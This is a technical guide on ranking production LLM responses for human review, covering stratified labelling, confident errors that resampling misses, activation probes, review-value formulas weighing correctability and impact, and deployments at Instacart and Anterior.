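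The number of wrong responses in the labelled sample limits how many signals the team can use. A random sample of 400 responses takes 20 hours to read and contains about 20 errors. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten errors per weight, which allows only two signals. The team could instead label 250 random responses from the 1,350 that the judge flagged and 150 random responses from the other 8,650. It would then have about 76 errors, enough for seven signals.

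Such a sample has a much higher share of flagged responses than the log, so the team has to weight it. Each flagged response stands for 1,350/250 = 5.4 responses in the log, and each unflagged one for about 58. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) uses the same kind of correction to estimate error rates for 46,479 translations from 3,000 labelled ones that include extra high-risk cases. In the running example, only one or two of the 150 unflagged responses would be wrong, but with a weight of about 58 each, they could change the result considerably. The labelled set is therefore mainly useful for training the model to rank the responses that the judge has already flagged.

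The team should test the combined score on responses that it did not use to fit the weights, and keep the best single signal if the combined score finds no more errors than that signal in 250 reads. Elaborate combinations often do no better than simple rules. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose between majority voting and more elaborate ways of combining judges, and chose majority voting on all eight external factuality datasets.

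A team can also divide the review queue between two scores without fitting any weights. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, tests a policy that selects some answers for review because they look most uncertain from the model's output and the rest by a score from the model's internal activations. In the running example, a team might read the 150 responses with the lowest judge scores and then the 100 of the rest that score lowest on another signal. The team would then still have a chance of reading errors that the judge rated highly.

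## How can confident errors be found?

Ranking by uncertainty finds errors on which the model's output varies but misses confident errors, which are wrong responses that the model repeats when asked again or to which its outputs give high confidence. Suppose that half of the 500 wrong responses in the running example, and 90 percent of the right ones, come out the same in all eight resamples. The 1,200 responses that vary, 250 of them wrong, go to the front of the queue. The other 8,800 include 250 confident errors. Agreement can't rank these 8,800 because it is the same for all of them, and a reviewer who reads them at random needs to read about 35 to find one error.

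Confident errors seem to make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 resamples all had the same meaning as the original answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with size, while other errors became much rarer. Gulati and Wunder found a similar pattern when they had two models answer school maths problems five more times and took the majority answer. Voting corrected 120 of the 229 errors made by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 19 of the 77 made by the more accurate Gemma 3 12B.

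Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This is almost true by definition, since an error that every resample repeats has hardly any entropy, while some right answers vary between resamples. P(True), which does not rely on resampling, did somewhat better on these errors, at 0.53 to 0.75.

### Wrong about something the model knows

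A model may be certain of a wrong answer because it learned something false. It may also answer a plain question correctly but get it wrong when other text is added. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied the second case in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They chose factual questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one using its most likely answer and five using random sampling. They then put a short text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the answers that became wrong.

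The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers still counted as confident. The same questions also tended to produce confident errors when either of two different texts was added to the prompt. For Mistral 7B on trivia, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for randomly chosen errors. Gemma 2's wrong answers had about the same confidence with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion.

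Simhi and colleagues used texts that they knew would cause errors, so their percentages do not show how common such errors are in production. But their experiment suggests that resampling misses these errors because each resample includes the same misleading text, so the model is likely to repeat the mistake. A team could reword the request before resampling, or remove the parts of the conversation that the question does not need. The paper did not test whether this detects errors, but the answers it studied did change when the wording around the question changed.

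### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model's output probabilities are calculated from the last layer's activations, but they only measure how likely each token is to come next. The activations may therefore contain information about whether an answer is right that hardly affects the probabilities.

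In *Confidently Wrong*, the study of financial questions, Wang built a probe from the activations at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The layer gives a list of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, for each token of the answer. If h_t is the list for token t and the answer has T tokens, the average is

h̄ = (1/T) × Σ h_t.

Logistic regression then uses answers already labelled right or wrong to find a weight for each number in the list, and a constant b. The trust score for a new answer is

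m = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h̄ + b)),

where w·h̄ is the sum of the numbers in h̄, each multiplied by its weight. The team reads the answers with the lowest m first.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and a three-token answer had the lists (0.2, 1.0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2). The average is (0.4, 0.6). With weights of 2 and −3 and a constant of 0.5, the sum is 0.8 − 1.8 + 0.5 = −0.5, so m is 0.38.

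Running a fitted probe takes very little computation, because the system can compute m from activations the model already produces as it writes. But a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training answers, so the team has to test it on other answers. Wang also kept all questions about the same document in either the training data or the test data. Splitting the questions at random instead raised the measured AUROC by up to 0.03.

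### Financial questions

Wang tested the probe on two sets of questions about company filings. FinQA has about 6,100 usable questions that take several steps of arithmetic, and TAT-QA has 1,138 mostly shorter ones. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered each question, and software checked their answers against reference answers. An answer counted as confident if all eight resamples agreed with it. The table gives the results for FinQA. The shares of unanimous errors come from the paper's counts.

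| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70 percent | 60 percent | 68 percent |
| Unanimous answers that were wrong | 23 percent | 15 percent | 20 percent |
| Errors that were unanimous | 62 percent | 13 percent | 44 percent |
| AUROC on unanimous answers: probe | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |
| AUROC on unanimous answers: best single output score | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
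| AUROC on unanimous answers: four output scores combined | 0.646 | 0.540 | 0.646 |
| All errors caught at a 20 percent budget: probe | 45 percent | 38 percent | 44 percent |
| All errors caught: P(True) | 37 percent | 36 percent | 32 percent |
| All errors caught: output scores combined | 38 percent | 38 percent | 38 percent |
| Unanimous errors caught at a 20 percent budget: probe | 40 percent | 26 percent | 33 percent |
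| Unanimous errors caught: P(True) | 23 percent | 7 percent | 22 percent |

Reading a random fifth of the answers would catch 20 percent of the unanimous errors. P(True) caught barely more than that for two of the models and much less for Llama, because visibly uncertain answers took up most of the review queue.

In the invented log, a reviewer who read 250 of the 8,800 unanimous responses at random would find about 7 of their 250 errors. Under the normal model used earlier, the reviewer would find about 15 if the 250 were chosen by a score with an AUROC of 0.60 on these responses, and about 39 if the AUROC were 0.75. Even with a good probe, the reviewer would find only one confident error every 19 minutes.

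For Llama, the probe and the combined output scores each found 38 percent of all errors. Only 13 percent of Llama's errors were unanimous, so most of them could already be detected from its outputs. Over all of Llama's answers, agreement among the eight resamples had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.764 for the probe. A team can check whether its system resembles Llama or Qwen by resampling errors that its reviewers found by reading randomly chosen responses. Resampling 50 errors eight times each takes 400 calls.

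Splitting the budget between the combined output scores and the probe did not reliably help either. At a 20 percent budget, the split caught between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more errors than the probe alone, and all three differences could be due to chance. For Llama, the split caught only 16 percent of the unanimous errors, while the probe alone caught 26 percent.

The probe helped most when the model had the right figures but did the wrong calculation. These cases made up 38 to 53 percent of the unanimous errors, and the probe's AUROC on them was 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined output scores. The probe had a similar advantage on answers with the wrong sign, and a smaller one when the model had picked the wrong figure from the filing.

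A probe can also do better than chance without detecting anything the model has learned. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.625, because even those activations reflect surface features of the text. This test used 800 questions and wasn't limited to unanimous answers, so it gives only a rough baseline for them. Still, Llama's 0.701 looks much less impressive compared with 0.625 than with the 0.5 expected by chance.

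The results for TAT-QA are weaker. The probe was ahead by 0.06 to 0.12 on unanimous answers, but these included only 44 to 74 errors per model, and two of the three confidence intervals include zero.

### A model that is 94 percent right

FinQA answers were wrong 30 to 40 percent of the time, but Gulati and Wunder tested a probe on a case much closer to the running example. They reused the three models' judgments, described earlier, of their own answers to school maths problems (GSM8K) and harder ones (MATH). Their probe used activations from the point where the model is about to write its verdict, rather than an average over the answer. The activations came from 32 attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different tokens. Gulati and Wunder chose the heads that best separated right from wrong answers in the training data. Five small neural networks scored the activations,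 and the average of their scores was the trust score.

Gemma 3 12B got 80 of 1,319 GSM8K answers wrong, or 6.1 percent. A reviewer who checks 5 percent of the answers reads 66 of them. The 66 chosen by the probe included 39 of the 80 errors (48.7 percent recall, 59 percent precision). The 66 chosen by the judge's p(yes) included 21 (26.3 percent recall, 32 percent precision). With only 80 errors, the probe's true lead in recall could be anywhere from about 13 to 30 percentage points.

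| Model and problems | Answers that were wrong | Highest possible recall at a 5 percent budget | Recall with the probe | Recall with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1 percent | 82 percent | 48.7 percent | 26.3 percent |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1 percent | 62 percent | 40.2 percent | 30.8 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8 percent | 28 percent | 22.7 percent | 12.0 percent |
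| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4 percent | 27 percent | 25.4 percent | 20.0 percent |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0 percent | 19 percent | 17.0 percent | 15.7 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4 percent | 10 percent | 10.1 percent | 8.0 percent |

The probe found more errors in all six cases. Its lead is small in the last rows partly because there was little room for improvement. Nearly every answer it selected for Llama on MATH was wrong. On GSM8K, its lead for Gemma and Qwen shrank with larger budgets and was not reliable at 20 percent. The probe is most useful to a team that can read only a small part of its log.

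The probe was less consistently better than the judge at choosing which problems to solve again. For the 10 percent of GSM8K problems whose answers scored lowest, Gulati and Wunder generated five new answers and took a vote among them. For Llama, whose judge score was weak, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points higher when the probe chose the problems than when the judge did. For Gemma, accuracy was the same with either score. Finding more errors does not improve accuracy if the model repeats them when it tries again, so for a model like Gemma, the probe may be more useful for selecting answers for human review.

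A probe is also hard to test at this level of accuracy because there are few wrong answers to test it on. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a model that got 94 percent of its GSM8K answers right, so the test had 21 wrong answers, fewer than the 30 the study's plan required. A larger test had 85 wrong answers among 1,907. Adding activations to a score based on token confidence and features of the problem raised its AUROC by 0.059, but the interval, −0.039 to 0.156, included zero.

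### Does the probe detect errors or something easier?

Some published figures are far higher than these. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000 for probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of its four benchmarks was HaluEval, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that probes do much worse once the model writes its own answers. Models in production write their own answers, so figures there are likely to be lower.

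A probe may also pick up only what a good classifier could learn from the text. The four output scores Wang combined did not include the wording of the question or answer. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used a stronger baseline, trained on the prompt, the answer's text and format, token scores and agreement among resamples. Adding activations raised the AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to name entries in security catalogues, and by 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions. On the catalogue task, the name Qwen gave was enough by itself for an AUROC of 0.983, so there was little room for improvement.

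Li and colleagues averaged over all answers, while Wang found the largest benefit among unanimous ones, so both results can be true. A team with labels should first train a classifier on the text and output scores. It can then test whether a probe finds errors that the classifier misses.

A probe might predict whether the model would judge its answer correct, rather than whether the answer is correct. The two usually agree, so they are hard to separate with ordinary labels. The difference matters for confident errors because the model may judge those answers correct. Gulati and Wunder say that their experiments cannot settle the question. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examines cases where the two conflict, but for two of its models, it had only 13 and 4 examples of one kind of conflict on one general-knowledge test.

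Wang's data suggest that the probe picks up more than the model's expressed confidence. On FinQA, the probe's score still correlated with correctness (0.23 to 0.38) after Wang controlled for every confidence measure. Surface features of the text may explain part of that correlation.

### A new task needs a new probe

A probe trained on FinQA lost 0.07 to 0.16 of its AUROC on TAT-QA, and the same happened when a probe was trained on TAT-QA and tested on FinQA. The transferred probes usually did worse than the output scores, which need no training. In tests by Gulati and Wunder, moving a probe between GSM8K and MATH lowered its AUROC by 0.04 to 0.27, and the judge's p(yes) beat the transferred probe in five of six comparisons. The models also ran at different numerical precision and with different answer length limits on the two datasets, so the change of problems may not be the only cause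 of the drop.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found similar losses with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model. Its probes used activations from before the model began to answer. At low reasoning effort, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.845 on MATH, 0.710 on GSM8K and 0.611 on AIME, a maths competition. A probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.761 on GSM8K and 0.361 on AIME, which is worse than chance.

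A likely reason for these losses is that probes partly learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong. Wang also trained a probe on activations from before the model generated its answer, and it scored 0.70 to 0.73 on unanimous FinQA answers, close to the full probe. What such a probe learned about refund questions may be of little use if a company's traffic shifts to insurance claims.

Gulati and Wunder removed the part of the activations that they could predict from seven surface features, such as length. Probes moved from GSM8K to MATH then lost more AUROC than before, and the AUROC for Llama fell to 0.448. A classifier that used only the seven features lost at most 0.03 in any direction of transfer, though its AUROC was usually lower to begin with.

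Probes may also fail on agents. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), linear probes had an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.56 when predicting whether a particular run of an agent was correct. The paper attributes this to how little the outcome varied between runs on the same question. The agent was right in all ten runs on 64 questions and wrong in all ten on 23.

Each new probe needs labels. For Gemma on GSM8K, Gulati and Wunder fitted theirs on 7,466 answers, about 426 of them wrong. To find that many errors, the team in the running example would have to read about 8,500 random responses, which would use its whole review budget for 34 days. Software can label benchmark answers by comparing them with reference answers, but a production log doesn't contain any. Fewer labels may be enough, but neither Wang nor Gulati and Wunder tested how few.

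Reusing labels from the ranked queue to train the probe would save reading, but the probe might then miss confident errors. If an uncertainty score chose those responses, few of the labelled errors are confident ones, so the probe has few examples to learn from. Some of the training labels should therefore come from responses chosen at random.

### Larger models

Wang and Gulati and Wunder experimented on models with at most 12 billion parameters. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. The probes scored each token of a long answer to find invented names, dates and citations. On the 70B model, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Training the probe together with small additions to the model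 raised the AUROC to 0.90.

These results show that probes can work well beyond 12 billion parameters, but they measure only how well the probe ranks single details, not how many wrong responses a reviewer would find in a queue or how the probe does on errors that the model repeats. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did poorly on long ones, so a team whose system writes long replies should label long replies to train its probe.

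### When only an interface is available

A team that uses a model through a company's API usually cannot read its activations, but it can run the stored requests and responses through an open model and train a probe on that model's activations. Tan and colleagues did this with answers from Qwen2.5 7B. On self-consistent errors in science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen itself. A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors.

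However, Llama was ten times the size of the model it checked. A team that pays for one of the strongest commercial models would probably have to use a weaker open model as the checker, and the advantage might disappear.

The checker needs less knowledge of its own if it can read the documents behind the response. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters the retrieved passages, the question and the response. They fitted a logistic regression to the models' averaged activations, using 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth. These probes detected responses with unsupported content with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same models directly whether anything was unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728.

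Much of that difference may come from the labels, since the direct question used none. A text classifier trained on RAGTruth reached 0.864 without activations, and averaging its score with the best probe's gave 0.924. The test also mixed responses from six models, whose shares of unsupported responses ranged from about 9 percent to more than 50 percent, so a probe could gain from recognising the style of the weaker models. Rathmayr and colleagues report that for the two models near 10 percent, F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was about 0.40 at the standard threshold, compared with 0.76 overall for the largest probe. F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer, even if the probe ranks responses just as well.

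A team can find confident errors without a trained probe by checking responses against external evidence, such as the documents and tools that help a judge. For example, comparing a response with the refund policy reveals a wrong refund time even if all eight resamples repeat it. If the team has no record of its own, a model can search the web.

Checking details by web search also produces errors. To label their training data, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for evidence for each name, date or citation. In a test with planted errors, it found 729 of 904 and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged details. If those false flags were independent, a correct response with ten such details would have an 82 percent chance of at least one. They also counted a detail as an error if the search found too little information. For a review queue, it makes more sense to put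 details that a source contradicts ahead of those that no source mentions.

Checking every claim by search is slow and expensive. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each requiring several searches and model calls. A team can start with facts it already stores, such as prices, dates and order details, because software can look these up for all 10,000 responses. When no record or test can settle a question, such as whether a summary leaves out something important, a person may have to read the response to find a confident error.

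## Should the most suspicious response always be read first?

Reading the least trusted responses first is the best order if every error is equally useful to find and every response takes equally long to read. Neither is true in most logs. A reviewer can correct some errors in seconds, while others are hard to correct even with all the evidence. Errors also differ in the harm they do, from a wrong refund date that annoys a customer to a wrong dose that can injure a patient. Once a team has read ten replies that quote last year's refund terms, it learns almost nothing from another.

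### Review value

The review value of a response is the benefit expected from reading it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* calculates it as

V = r × c × h / q,

where r is the estimated chance that the response is wrong, c is how readily someone can correct the error, h is the error's impact and q is the cost of reading the response. The correctability c is itself a product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how clearly the evidence identifies what needs correcting, and the other how clear and close to unique the correction is. The paper sets q to 1 for every response and assigns c and h by type of error.

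| Type of error | Correctability c | Impact h | Review value if the error is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Reversed direction, such as "rose" for "fell" | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Conclusion that does not match the evidence | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |

An answer overstates its scope if it says a drug helps patients when the trial included only adults with a mild form of the disease. The evidence shows that the claim is too broad, but the claim could be narrowed in several ways, so c is low.

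Suppose one response has an 80 percent chance of containing a scope error and another has a 40 percent chance of containing a wrong number. The first has a review value of 0.8 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.14, and the second has 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.40, so the reviewer should read the second one first, although it is half as likely to be wrong. With these weights, even a response that is certain to contain a scope error comes after any response with more than an 18 percent chance of containing a wrong number.

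Reading time can also change the order. If an agent's trace takes 15 minutes to read and has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, the reviewer can expect to find 0.6 errors in that time. Reading five short replies instead, at three minutes each and with a 30 percent chance of error, would yield 1.5. Sorting by value per minute is not always optimal, because the time left at the end may be too short for the next response. But the loss is never more than the value of the first response that doesn't fit, which hardly matters in a queue of 250.

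A ranking by review value needs reasonably calibrated trust scores, unlike a ranking by risk alone. If the estimated chance of a wrong number were 10 percent instead of 40, the second response would have a value of 0.10 and fall below the scope error.

### A test with planted errors

The same paper tested the formula on 720 answers built from 120 facts, half from financial reports and half from scientific claims. The researchers wrote several versions of each answer, so that 360 were correct and 360 had one of the five types of error. They compared two ways to choose 144 answers (20 percent) for review. One used only a risk score. The other guessed the type of error from how the answer differed from its source, then multiplied the same risk score by c and h.

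With 360 errors and 144 reads, at least 60.0 percent of the errors had to go unread. Ranking by review value reached that minimum, and ranking by risk came close, at 60.5 percent. However, the source data could correct about 102 of the errors in the review-value queue, compared with about 43 in the risk queue. After repair, 71.6 percent of all errors remained when responses were ranked by review value and 88.1 percent when they were ranked by risk. Random reading would have left 91.1 percent, so ranking by risk was hardly better than chance at finding errors that the source data could repair.

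These figures depend heavily on the weights, which the researchers set by hand. Raising the correctability weights by 0.2 removed the advantage and left 88.8 percent of errors in place. This is probably because the change puts unsupported additions and mismatched conclusions above wrong numbers, and the benchmark treats mismatched conclusions as impossible to repair. Random changes of up to 0.2 in either direction were less harmful, and ranking by review value still beat ranking by risk in 94.3 percent of those trials.

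The errors were also planted, and no person repaired any of them. An answer counted as repaired if the queue selected it and a fixed rule could derive the right answer from the source. The rule and the weights both depend on the type of error, so the result mainly shows that a queue designed to favour certain errors will contain more of them. This is still useful to a team with good reasons for its weights.

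Half of the answers in the main test were wrong, compared with 5 percent in the running example. The researchers also ran a version with 5 percent wrong and the same 20 percent review budget. Both reading orders left about 16 percent of the errors unread, but ordering by review value lowered the share of errors remaining after review from 63.2 to 55.1 percent. A team that can read only 2.5 percent of its log has to be much more selective about which errors it reads than this test required.

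Favouring errors that are easy to correct can leave serious ones unread. In the main test, the unread errors made up 54.9 percent of the total impact when the queue used risk alone and 66.8 percent when it used review value. The conflict is clearer in a smaller test with 200 answers, 100 of them wrong, 40 reads, and a risk score supplied by a language model.

| Order of reading | Errors unread | Errors still standing after repair | Share of total impact unread |
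|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 64 percent | 75 percent | 68.8 percent |
| Risk × correctability | 63 percent | 64 percent | 77.4 percent |
| Risk × correctability × impact | 60 percent | 72 percent | 64.3 percent |

Leaving impact out of the formula led to the most repairs, while including it left the least harm in the responses that went unread. The team has to decide which result it wants before it chooses a formula.

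### Errors that never reach a reader

In one run of the main test, the review-value queue contained 56 of the 60 wrong numbers, 30 of the 60 reversed directions, 45 of the 120 mismatched conclusions, 13 of the 60 unsupported additions and none of the 60 scope errors. None of the 17 scope errors in the smaller test came up for review either.

In a production queue, this could go on for months. If the weights understate how common scope errors are or how easy they are to fix, nobody will find out without reading the suspected ones. A simple safeguard is to reserve a few of the 250 daily places, perhaps 10, for each suspected type of error.

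The weights should also mean something different when a team reads yesterday's log. The benchmark concerns answers that someone can correct before a user relies on them. It is too late for that when reading a log, so c should measure how easily an engineer can fix the cause of the error. A scope error may then deserve a high weight. If the system drops conditions because its instructions never mention them, adding one sentence to the instructions might prevent dozens of errors a day.

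*Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that improves small models using their production traces. The system similarly labels each group of failures as either fixable by training or external, meaning caused by something like a badly designed prompt or an ambiguous input. A team that can edit its prompts would consider many of the external failures the easiest to fix.

### When one failure mode fills the queue

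A ranked queue tends to place similar errors close together, because responses that fail for the same reason often get similar trust scores. Some models make a large share of their errors in a few ways. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) trained small programs, called filters, to recognise faulty output. When one 7-billion-parameter model wrote MLIR, a code format used inside compilers, the three best of 20 filters caught 51.7 percent of the errors. One filter that looked for just three nonexistent operations matched 35 percent of them. Errors in replies to customers are probably more varied, since a compiler format has strict rules that a model can break in the same way every time.

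Suppose 120 of the 250 least trusted responses in the running example concern refund times, and 100 of those quote last year's terms. The other 130 responses contain 40 errors with various causes. If the team reads the queue in order, it finds 140 errors, but 100 of them need the same fix.

The team could instead read only ten of the refund responses and use the other 110 places for the next responses in line from outside that group. If a quarter of those 110 are wrong, the team finds about 8 refund errors and 67 or 68 others. Error recall falls from 0.28 to 0.15, but the team sees about 70 percent more errors with other causes. For a failure mode that accounts for 2 percent of those other errors, the chance of seeing at least one case rises from 55 to 74 percent.

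Instead of setting a hard limit, the team can multiply a response's value by 0.8 for each earlier response from the same group, so the second counts for 80 percent, the third for 64 percent and the sixth for 33 percent. A sixth response with an 80 percent chance of being wrong then has a value of 0.26 and comes after a response from a new group with a 30 percent chance of being wrong. This keeps the rest of a large group in the queue, but someone still has to choose the factor of 0.8.

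### Grouping by cause

The team has to form groups before it can limit their size, and a common way to do this is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Software can use this similarity to group texts without any labels. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested this approach, using a language model to describe what the items in each group had in common. It also tested giving a model all the failed cases at once and asking what they had in common, and asking how the failed cases differed from the successful ones.

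Embeddings of requests tend to group them by topic rather than by the cause of the error. Two replies about refunds may be wrong for unrelated reasons, and one outdated document may cause errors in replies about refunds, exchanges and gift cards. If a judge model has explained why each response is suspicious, the team can group those explanations instead. They are closer to the cause, provided the judge has identified it correctly.

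*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes a way to keep the groups up to date. A model reads the trace of a failed run, infers the most likely cause and compares it with the description of every existing group. If one fits, the model adds the trace to that group and can rename the group if its description would mislead later assignments. Otherwise, it creates a new group. The method starts from known failures, so in a review queue it suits responses that a person has already marked as wrong.

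Reading only ten responses from each large group also distorts the counts, because a failure mode with 100 cases a day looks no more common than one with ten. The team should record the full size of each group before it applies the limit. If 8 of the 10 refund responses it read were wrong, it can estimate that about 96 of the 120 in the group are wrong, although a sample of ten leaves a wide margin of error.

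### When every error counts

A limit makes sense when the team wants to learn how the system fails, but it makes little sense when each wrong response needs its own correction. If the responses are payments to customers, for example, a hundred wrong payments must all be corrected even if they have the same cause. Recognising the cause can still reduce the reading, because software may be able to find and reverse all hundred at once.

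Instacart, a grocery delivery company, has a task of this kind. Its PARSE system, which Lin describes in *Scaling Catalog Attribute Extraction with Multi-modal LLMs*, reads product descriptions and photographs and fills in details such as flavour or the number of sheets in a box of tissues. A description may mention several flavours, only one of which belongs to the product on sale. A wrong value stays in the catalogue until someone corrects it, so finding one is useful even if the same kind of mistake has already been found on 49 other products.

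PARSE gets its trust score from a second prompt that works much like P(True). Human auditors review and correct the values with low scores. PARSE also periodically samples the results for new products, and people or a model evaluate the sample to see whether quality has dropped. The correction queue is separate from this sample, as it should be, but Lin doesn't report how many errors the queue catches.

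For many catalogue entries, ranking by risk and ranking by review value would give a similar order, because each catalogue value takes about as long to check and the auditor can usually correct it from the packaging. The effect of an error varies more. A product wrongly labelled "gluten-free" can make a customer ill, so a team with a similar catalogue might set a stricter cutoff for such claims than for flavours.

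### Anterior's medical queue

Anterior, the company that helps insurers decide on treatment requests, uses more than risk to order its queue. In his 2025 talk for AI Engineer, Christopher Lovejoy explains that a separate evaluator, which can be a judge model, a set of logical checks or both, gives each decision a confidence grade. Anterior combines this grade with the cost of the procedure, the risk of bias and past error rates, and reorders the queue as these change. Procedure cost resembles the impact h, and past error rates can improve the estimate of r. Lovejoy gives no formula or weights for combining the factors.

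The system can send a case with a low grade to Anterior's own clinicians, pass it to a different pipeline, perhaps with more expensive models, or show it to the customer's team in their dashboard.

Lovejoy reports that fewer than ten clinical experts review tens of thousands of cases, while an unnamed competitor hired more than 800 nurses. He does not say over what period the experts review those cases, and the two companies may do different work. He also reports that the AI's reviews agreed with human reviews 94 percent of the time, while human reviewers agreed with each other 95 percent of the time. These are a company's own figures, without a published method.

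Agreement of 94 percent is easy to reach when errors are rare. Anterior has since published a comparison of its system's decisions with those of registered nurses on 7,166 real cases (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026, *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*). The decisions differed in 5.8 percent of cases for women and 6.3 percent for men, so an evaluator that approved every one of the system's decisions would have agreed with the nurses about 94 percent of the time. Lovejoy's figure may come from harder cases, which would make it more meaningful. To judge the queue, one would need to know how many of the nurses' corrections the evaluator had flagged.

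The study by Selvaraj and colleagues is the company's most detailed published account, but it covers fairness rather than the queue. It tested whether error rates differed by more than five percentage points between groups of patients. They did not differ by that much by sex, age or type of insurance. Race was recorded for only 920 patients, and the results for race were inconclusive after adjustment for the medical guideline involved. A queue that takes account of the risk of bias could give extra places to groups with inconclusive results, since comparing them requires more labelled cases.

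Points of Light's case study *Removing Inefficiencies During Prior Authorization Using an AI-Enabled Clinical Reasoning Engine* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement in an actual deployment. Anterior's system approves high-confidence requests at once and sends the others to clinicians at WNS-HealthHelp, a company that reviews treatment requests for insurers. In preliminary data, the share of automatic approvals was around 75 percent. Anterior's own clinicians continually audit a sample of cases.

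The case study also reports 99.24 percent accuracy. *Make your LLM app a Domain Expert* (Lovejoy, 2025) shows the same number on a slide as an F1 score, up from 95.73 percent after eight weeks of work with one customer. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, and neither source gives a sample size. Before the system was introduced, according to the case study, more than 95 percent of requests were eventually approved. If 95 percent of requests deserve approval and F1 treats approvals as the class to detect, a system that approved everything would have an F1 score of 97.4 percent.

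### Attaching scores to traces

A team can build a queue with ordinary monitoring software, because many platforms can store a trust score beside each trace. *Automatically find the bad LLM responses in your LLM Evals with Cleanlab*, by Mauck, gives example code for MLflow, an open-source platform that records traces. Mauck works for Cleanlab, and the example uses the company's TLM score.

The program downloads the stored traces, which it can filter by date or tag. It takes each trace's identifier, prompt and response, then sends all the prompts and responses to TLM in a single batch. It puts the scores and explanations in a table with one row per trace. Sorting the table from the lowest score up produces the queue. The program then uses the identifiers to save each score and explanation as tags on the original trace, where they appear in MLflow's interface.

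In the worked example, GPT-4o mini answered five trivia questions. One was to name the third month of the year in alphabetical order. The model first answered March, then listed the months correctly, placed March eighth and gave February as its final answer. TLM gave the response a score of 0.04, the lowest of the five, and its explanation gave the right answer, December. Five questions illustrate the steps but are too few to show how many errors the score would find in a real log.

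The code needs some changes before a team uses it on production traffic. TLM needs the system's instructions, which Mauck warns a trace may not contain by default. The sample code also reads only the first two messages of each request, so in a longer conversation it would score the final reply without the messages that led to it. The saved tags are visible in the interface, so the team has to hide them from reviewers.

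Langfuse's *Automated Evaluations with Cleanlab* applies the same steps to all traces from the past 24 hours and saves the explanation as a comment on the score. Cleanlab's *Automatically Find Inaccurate LLM Responses in Evaluation and Observability Platforms* lists Arize Phoenix and Langtrace as two more platforms that work with TLM.

### A day's queue, step by step

For the running example, a daily routine could look like this:

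1. Download the last 24 hours of traces, about 10,000, and give each response a trust score.
2. Send responses that break a decisive rule, such as a refund larger than the price, straight to the engineers.
3. Take the 1,000 least trusted of the rest and have a judge model name the most likely type of error in each.
4. Calculate the review value from the estimated risk, the weights for that type of error and the expected reading time.
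5. Group the 1,000 responses by suspected cause, record the size of each group, and fill the queue from the highest value down with at most ten from any group.
6. Add the random slice, meaning responses drawn at random whatever their trust score, then shuffle the queue and hide the scores.
7. For each response, record the verdict, the failure mode if it is wrong, and the minutes the reviewer spent.

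Starting with the 1,000 least trusted responses saves 9,000 judge calls, but no later step can recover the errors among the other 9,000.

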